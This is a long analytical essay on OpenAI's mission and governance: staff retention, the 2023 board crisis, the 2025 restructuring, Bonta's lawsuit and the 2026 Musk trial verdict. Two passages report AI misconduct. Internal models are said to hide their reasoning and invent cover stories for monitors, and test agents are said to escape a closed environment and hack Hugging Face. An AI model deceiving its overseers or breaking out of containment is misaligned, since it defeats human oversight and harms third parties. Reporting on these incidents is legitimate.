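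Altman had claimed that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. In *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort*, Sternlicht (2025) pointed out that Altman now appeared to be at least partly wrong. According to Futurism, Altman conceded in a message to staff on 30 June that Meta had hired "a few great people", but said it had gone "quite far down their list". He called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful" and predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries".

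In the same message, he told researchers that OpenAI was reviewing their pay. Gizmodo took this as a quiet admission that the mission might no longer be enough. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'* joked that money is mercenary when Meta offers it and missionary when OpenAI does. Paying missionaries well isn't hypocritical, but OpenAI would not have needed to bring up pay that week if it had been sure its staff would stay for the mission.

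Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic employees. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that employees were staying anyway. Their decision to stay is probably the best evidence that some people will turn down money for a lab like Anthropic. But they also owned shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, so staying may not have cost them much.

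Published retention figures seem to support Amodei. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm, used a database of 650 million professionals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, it counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with the same employer two years later. Fortune (2026) published figures from the data company Zeki on how many research and advanced engineering staff each lab hires for every one who leaves.

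| Lab | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, but its retention was only two percentage points higher than Google DeepMind's. Anthropic was so small when the employees in SignalFire's group joined that two points could mean a handful of people. DeepMind also did nearly as well even though Google had already softened its mission, which suggests that a secure job with good colleagues and plenty of computing power can keep people about as well as a mission can.

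Zeki's ratios of hires to departures reflect growth more than loyalty. If two labs with 1,000 employees each lose 100 of them in a year, but one hires 1,000 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 and 2, although staff left both at the same rate. Slower hiring could therefore explain some of the fall in DeepMind's ratio from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely for DeepMind. Fortune (2025) treated this as a sign that Anthropic was winning the competition for talent. It probably was, but SignalFire expected some of the imbalance because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team to recruit from.

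Three months later, another SignalFire report found that Meta did best among the big technology companies, with two engineers joining for each one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster but were too small and young for anyone to judge their retention well.

None of these figures separate belief in a mission from the other reasons to join or stay at a lab. Anthropic offered a safety mission, but also valuable shares, well-known colleagues and access to some of the world's best models. Leike's complaint about computing power was also about safety, since he needed it for safety research. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman came back, they were defending their colleagues and their leader, but also a share sale that could have made many of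 them rich.

A fair test would need people who had similar job offers from labs with different missions, and details of the pay and shares they were offered. The former OpenAI employees who say they turned down Google come close, but reports on their brief don't mention what either company offered them. Missions probably helped labs recruit people who already worried about AI, especially in the early years. There is much less evidence that missions persuaded anyone else to accept lower pay.

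### Staff who stay and object

A lab that recruits by promising safety also ends up with employees who will hold it to that promise. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or invented cover stories for the people monitoring them.

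Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are. Staff were also worried before these models existed. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, Perrigo (2024) covered a government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern at leading labs was "difficult to overstate". But in 2026 the employees were worried about models their companies had already built and would soon have to decide whether to sell.

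An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited its training delay. Neither company denied that its staff had doubts.

One proposal is for labs to keep their most capable models internal and sell only what the models produce, such as scientific results. Anthropic objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because a company can still misuse a model or lose control of it internally. The proposal would also create a problem for OpenAI, whose mission statement appealed both to recruits who wanted to prevent a disaster and to recruits who wanted everyone to have access to powerful AI. If OpenAI kept its best models internal, the people who joined for the sake of access could reasonably say they hadn't signed up for that.

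## Who could decide what OpenAI's mission required in 2023 and 2025?

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and its nonprofit board each claimed to be protecting the mission. The staff won, even though OpenAI had designed its 2019 structure to give the board final legal authority.

### The structure of 2019

The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duty to the mission. They controlled the capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, which employed most of the staff and owed the nonprofit any profits above the caps on its investors' returns. Microsoft later invested in a subsidiary of OpenAI LP, OpenAI Global.

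In OpenAI Global's operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money, and that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. It advised them to treat an investment "in the spirit of a donation", adding that it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed.

Someone also had to decide how the mission applied to particular deals. In July 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license technology to pay for building AGI, but not if that conflicted with the mission. Microsoft had no rights to AGI itself, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. Because AGI was loosely defined, the directors' interpretation of the term could end the access of OpenAI's most important partner to new technology.

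Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) mocked the new arrangement, writing that OpenAI had "switched sectors willy-nilly". That was an exaggeration, since the nonprofit survived and kept control, but the magazine was right to be suspicious of a plan that relied so heavily on the board.

Sam Altman presented the board's power as a reason to trust OpenAI. In May 2023 he told Congress that the company's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. A month later, at a Bloomberg conference, he said that nobody should trust one person with this technology. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important."

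### Five days in November

The board had shrunk to six people by then. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman.

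OpenAI's board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They also wrote that OpenAI was structured to advance its mission and that they remained committed to that mission. They gave no example of Altman failing to be candid.

When employees asked Sutskever that day whether this was a coup, he replied that it was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". According to The Information, he described that mission as making sure OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company might collapse. Toner answered, according to The New York Times, that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

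These two interpretations conflict. OpenAI has to survive if its mission requires it to build AGI, as Sutskever put it, but the company is only a means to an end if the mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it.

On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The signatories quoted the board as telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", a statement they clearly expected readers to find outrageous. They accused the directors of lacking care for the mission, and said executives had told the board that its resignation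 would serve the mission best.

Sutskever signed the letter too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman posted that "the mission continues" while he was preparing to join Microsoft. Late on Tuesday he agreed to return to OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

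Toner had the better reading of OpenAI's documents. OpenAI could fulfil its mission under the Charter by helping someone else achieve it, and its investors had accepted that they could lose their entire investment.

But destroying the company that week wouldn't necessarily have served the mission. Most of the staff would have gone to Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's existing technology and owed no duty to humanity. If the directors hadn't given in, the same team would probably have done similar work with no nonprofit above it. The directors could lawfully let OpenAI collapse, but they couldn't make its employees work for them, and a planned share sale gave many employees a large financial reason to want Altman back.

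### What the dispute was about

Many reporters first assumed that the directors had removed the chief executive because they feared AI and thought he was moving too fast. Sutskever worked on controlling superintelligence, and Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned about AI catastrophes. Reuters then reported that researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity, but a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

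Shear wrote within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

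Two months later, Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account is compatible with the review. The directors weren't trying to stop a particular product, but they couldn't judge whether OpenAI was fulfilling its mission if they didn't believe what its chief executive told them. They might have persuaded more people if they had explained this on the first day.

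Eric Eisenberg's theory of strategic ambiguity predicts that a vague goal will favour whoever has the authority to interpret it. OpenAI's directors had that authority in 2023, but they lost the dispute over Sam Altman's firing within five days because others could quote the mission statement against them.

### The plan to remove the nonprofit's control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit's board could not have removed Altman. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would own some of the PBC's shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

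OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly because it needed money. It wrote that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, and that it now needed far more than donors could provide. Its recent investors had also demanded the right to withdraw from some commitments, or to get their money back with interest, if OpenAI didn't simplify its structure. OpenAI complained that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", a restriction it had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

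The mission sentence would have stayed the same, but the nonprofit would have pursued it by giving away money instead of governing AGI. The most detailed objection was Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), addressed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that April. Its signers included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

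The signatories began with the distinction Toner had relied on, between building AGI and making sure that it benefits everyone. They cited a 1991 Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which held that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. They argued that a fair price for control was therefore not enough, because no sum of money could buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI elsewhere. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

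OpenAI answered that it had to compete for money and staff to achieve anything at all. This has some support in the Charter, where OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge and that advocacy alone would not be enough. The signatories replied that the nonprofit's duty to the public was the main reason to prefer OpenAI over its competitors, and that OpenAI was proposing to remove that duty. They added that if the aim was for an American lab to reach AGI before a Chinese one, OpenAI could help another American lab.

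I find the letter convincing about what the mission meant, but less convincing about how much the nonprofit's control mattered in practice. The board had tried to use that control in 2023 and failed. The signatories partly conceded this, writing that blocking the plan would not be enough and that the board also needed independence, information, its own staff and the will to resist management.

OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan on 5 May 2025. The nonprofit would keep control, but OpenAI would remove the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by attorneys general Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. The letter, the former employees' brief and Musk's lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but only the attorneys general could have gone to court on the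 public's behalf. In September, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI signed its agreement with California on 27 October and completed the restructuring the next day. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the earlier arrangements. The main differences follow.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
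|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit managed it | The nonprofit had no special powers | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission before profit | Always | Not required | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more |
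| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's safety decisions. But the contract doesn't define "safety and security", and it refers to a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI hasn't published. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, might not count as a safety decision, in which case the PBC's directors could weigh the mission against profit as usual.

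The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. At the time of the agreement, every other member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the PBC's. OpenAI says it arranged this to "avoid fragmented governance". The agreement required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and annual training for those on both boards about their separate duties. Most directors must also be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent.

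Shareholders can also remove directors of the PBC by a two-thirds vote, a power they didn't have under the old structure. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it.

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, is better off than before unless OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders had in mind. OpenAI has never disclosed what the old caps added up to, but suppose, for illustration, that the total was $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $10 billion under the old terms and would get $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received more than $9 trillion under the old terms and would now get $2.6 trillion, excluding the warrant.

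The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would reward the Foundation for favouring speed when the public needed caution. The Foundation's 26% stake creates a similar problem, because even in a safety decision a director could argue that a higher share price serves the mission by paying for more medical research.

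The board also lost some of its power to decide what counts as AGI. Under a new deal with Microsoft, a panel of independent experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have built it. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). Its rights to OpenAI's models no longer end with AGI. These changes protected Microsoft from a board that could have declared AGI early to end Microsoft's rights, but they also removed one of the nonprofit's strongest powers.

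### Who can enforce the terms

The Delaware Attorney General's office describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity" and says that state law makes the Attorney General their representative.

Under the agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It applies only to the parties, so users and critics have no rights under it. Senior managers of the PBC must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and must provide timely information. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes.

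He gets 21 days' notice of a change to the PBC's mission, but he would have to persuade a judge to stop the change. The Foundation's board could also give up the special shares through which it controls the PBC, and most of the board's members are also directors of the PBC. In practice, the mission depends on two elected officials and their successors, who may have other priorities.

### Did the settlement save the mission?

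Taylor argued that the restructuring kept the mission "at the center" because the nonprofit still controlled the business and would have more to spend as the business grew, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Senator Chris Coons of Delaware was "thrilled" that a nonprofit remained in control.

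The settlement also gave the attorneys general regular meetings and a list of specific promises to check. They could always have supervised the old nonprofit, but they had neither of these. Not For Private Gain suggested that they might now oversee OpenAI more closely in practice, even though the nonprofit they supervised had less power.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the nonprofit board's dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023, but the directors responsible were soon gone, which supports his conclusion. Alnoor Ebrahim's objection that a mission without the word "safety" makes the boards hard to hold accountable also applies here. Directors must put the mission first in safety decisions,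 but the mission doesn't specify how much danger to accept for how much benefit.

The settlement preserved much that the December 2024 plan would have given up. It still weakened the mission relative to the promises of 2019, since the mission no longer comes before profit in most decisions. Those promises were stronger in writing than in practice, however, because the board had been unable to use its most important power when it tried.

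### The first year under the terms

Kolter said in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed the powers his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). Testifying in the Musk trial in May 2026, he said the committee had formally asked for two model delays and had caused others by requesting more data, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the nonprofit's control is real, although he didn't say which models the committee had delayed or for how long.

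OpenAI faced a much harder challenge that July, when AI agents it was testing escaped from a closed environment and spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but decided they didn't need to stop testing. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

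These were decisions about safety and security, so under the agreement only the mission should have counted. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that term. But the term restricts what directors may consider, and employees seem to have made the decisions. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The coalition also found no sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had any staff of its own. Taylor had testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

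Even the grants started slowly. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff in March and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of the value of its stake, which was by then worth nearly $200 billion.

OpenAI met the agreement's requirements for its boards but did little more. In July it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, only to the nonprofit's board. That left nine of the 11 directors on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also noted that Taylor, whom OpenAI counts as independent, runs a company that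 is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Christiano's appointment mattered because he has spent years working on how to control advanced AI and joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

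Bonta had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised his office timely information about its operations.

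An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had also published technical reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to companies regardless of their stated missions. Those claims may be easier to prove than a breach of the mission. He asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from risky ones. If he wins, a judge could decide which safeguards OpenAI needs without interpreting the mission.

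## What did the Musk trial settle about OpenAI's founding mission?

Elon Musk's lawsuit, unlike Bonta's, was about what OpenAI's founders had set it up to do. Musk filed it in federal court on 5 August 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May a jury found that he had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission.

### What Musk had to prove

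Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust. He accused them and OpenAI's public benefit corporation of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly kept a benefit received at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach with its investments.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated early on that the whole case would depend on whether Musk's donations created a trust, according to Fortune (2025). Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) reported that she gave jurors the example of a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, which creates a trust, while a general gift to the hospital does not. Musk therefore had to show that he gave his $38 million for a specific purpose and that the defendants then departed from it.

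Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The judge had been fairly receptive to this argument when she sent the case to trial in January 2026. Her ruling, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gave the example of a gift to a hospital for "medical research", which could create a trust even though such a hospital already does research. The example she gave the jury was narrower and probably less helpful to Musk.

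Musk also sued for fraud, but the judge let him drop those claims on 24 April, shortly before the trial, according to *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's, 2026). To win them, he would have had to prove that Altman and Brockman knowingly made a false promise and that he reasonably relied on it. His lawyers wanted to concentrate on the claims most closely related to OpenAI's "public charitable mission", a phrase from their filing quoted in *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

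Musk also promised not to seek an award for himself or xAI, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). He wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he also sought to have Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

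### Musk's case

Musk told the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity," according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos.

Musk's donations were the easiest part of his case to prove. He gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and paid $12.7 million in office rent until September 2020. In an email of 20 September 2017, he told his co-founders either to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that he would also like to continue with the nonprofit. These replies are among the best evidence of a promise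 to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, but both men were only expressing a preference.

Musk left the board in February 2018. After creating its capped-profit company in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. An OpenAI representative testified that the original profit cap was "north of $250 billion". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

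In March 2018, after seeing Altman's plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he couldn't imagine donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". His comment is good evidence of how an informed outsider understood OpenAI at the time, though it doesn't show that any donor had set conditions.

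Musk said the charity was stolen in January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. According to FindLaw's copy of the order, Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion in return, and this cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025, more than doubling after four increases. Musk could reasonably argue that a cap growing that quickly did little to limit Microsoft's return.

### OpenAI's case

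OpenAI answered that nobody had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself. The emails OpenAI published in December 2024 support the second point well. In July 2017 Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". In August an OpenAI program beat the best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, as OpenAI's proposed new form.

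The talks failed over control. Zilis wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the equity. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI summarises this as a demand for absolute control, but in the same sentence Musk added that "this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people and his influence to fall to about 25%.

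Sutskever and Brockman didn't believe Musk would give up control so easily. On 20 September they wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. Nine minutes later, Musk sent his email about continuing as a nonprofit. His lawyers cited that email as proof of his commitment to the nonprofit, but it was also his answer to co-founders who had just refused him control of a for-profit.

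Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. After Musk left the board, Altman sent him the proposed terms of the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the jurors that Musk's donations had come without conditions. OpenAI also argued that nobody had stolen the charity, because its stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion.

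Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to one that overshadowed the nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). This position is coherent, but it makes his complaint a matter of degree and fits badly with a condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. His other condition, open source, was also weak, because he had replied "Yup" when Sutskever told him in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science.

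### Brockman's notes

The most damaging exhibit for OpenAI was a set of private notes Brockman kept in 2017, which Musk called a diary. On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation) and that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him".

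Musk's lawyers presented these lines as proof that his co-founders had a secret plan. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives longer extracts and says that "committed" referred to a specific offer. In October, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats and their promise not to recruit colleagues away or quit for some time. OpenAI says they never accepted. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman wrote that they could instead say they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". In that passage he seems to be working out how to avoid lying.

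The longer extracts also show that Brockman was worried about wronging Musk and didn't mention the public. Musk's filing ended one quotation at "still wanting to do the for profit", but Brockman had gone on to write "just without him". He called it morally bankrupt "to convert to a b-corp without him".

OpenAI also chose its extracts selectively. It left out a question Brockman asked himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and his remark that November that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The judge quoted both. By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't fully account for Brockman and Altman reassuring Musk that they liked the nonprofit while Brockman privately preferred something else.

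In January the judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". The judge gave this as a reason to hold a trial and did not find that he had deceived anyone. The founders most likely reassured Musk in words loose enough to let them change their minds. In January 2018, for example, Brockman told him that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground.

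When Musk dropped the fraud claims, the notes lost much of their legal value. The jury could still use them to judge Brockman's credibility, but it no longer had to decide whether he had lied in 2017.

### Testimony about Altman's honesty

Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial attacking Altman's honesty. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified about their decision to remove him in 2023. In his closing argument, Molo told jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". Eddy replied that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, while nothing corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

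Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He said he felt that Musk had abandoned them and "jeopardized the mission", so each man was claiming to defend the mission from the other.

Before the verdict, the reporters at Piedmont Exedra thought the jurors might not fully believe either side. Afterwards William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The jurors must have rejected Musk's account of when he could have sued, but they could do that without believing Altman, and they did not answer any question about Altman's honesty.

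### The verdict

The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. A claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, before a cutoff date that he could bring it. The cutoffs differed because the claims had different time limits and Musk sued Microsoft three months after the other defendants.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cutoff date | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit | Three years | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
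| Unjust enrichment | The same, plus OpenAI's PBC | Two years | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 | None |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually and disclosed so little that he could not have discovered the breach before the 2023 deal. The defendants pointed to earlier warnings. Musk had testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

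The jury took less than two hours to find that both of Musk's claims against OpenAI were too late. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the verdict form had eight questions, and after that finding the jurors were instructed to skip the other six. Those covered whether Musk had proved any of his claims and whether his own delay or misconduct should defeat them. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim for breach of trust, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* explained.

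The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its answer. She adopted it the same day, citing "a substantial amount of evidence", and dismissed the claims.

The jurors rejected only Musk's claim that he had no reason to sue until later, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI breached its founding mission. Musk's donations may never have created a trust, in which case OpenAI had nothing to breach. Or they may have created one, which OpenAI breached in 2019 by moving its staff and technology into a company with investors. Even if Musk was right about the mission, he would have lost because he waited more than three years to sue.

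Savitt disagreed, saying "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one" and arguing that Musk had saved up his claims as a weapon against a competitor. He added that OpenAI was "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". Those claims may be true, but the jurors made no finding about Musk's motives or OpenAI's character. In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Molo pointed out that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

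Whether Musk's gifts created a trust remains unresolved. Gonzalez Rogers came closest to a view in March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She wrote that the question was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

### Headlines and the appeal

Many outlets presented the result as a triumph for OpenAI. DW called it "a decisive win" for Altman, and TechRadar, under the headline *Elon Musk's legal war with OpenAI ends in utter defeat*, wrote that the defeat left "very little room for interpretation". Both descriptions of the lawsuit are fair, and both outlets also reported that Musk had sued too late. But a reader who saw only TechRadar's headline could easily have concluded that the court had cleared OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

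Some of the specialist coverage was less accurate. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported a verdict that OpenAI and its leaders "did not breach Elon Musk's charitable trust", but also noted that the jury had answered only two of the eight questions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* said the jury had found them "not liable for breaching" the trust, which is correct about liability but easy to misread. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) stated the actual finding in its headline.

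The distinction hardly mattered to investors because Musk could no longer use this trial to break up the company. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public.

Musk lost on the question of when the alleged wrongdoing took place. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

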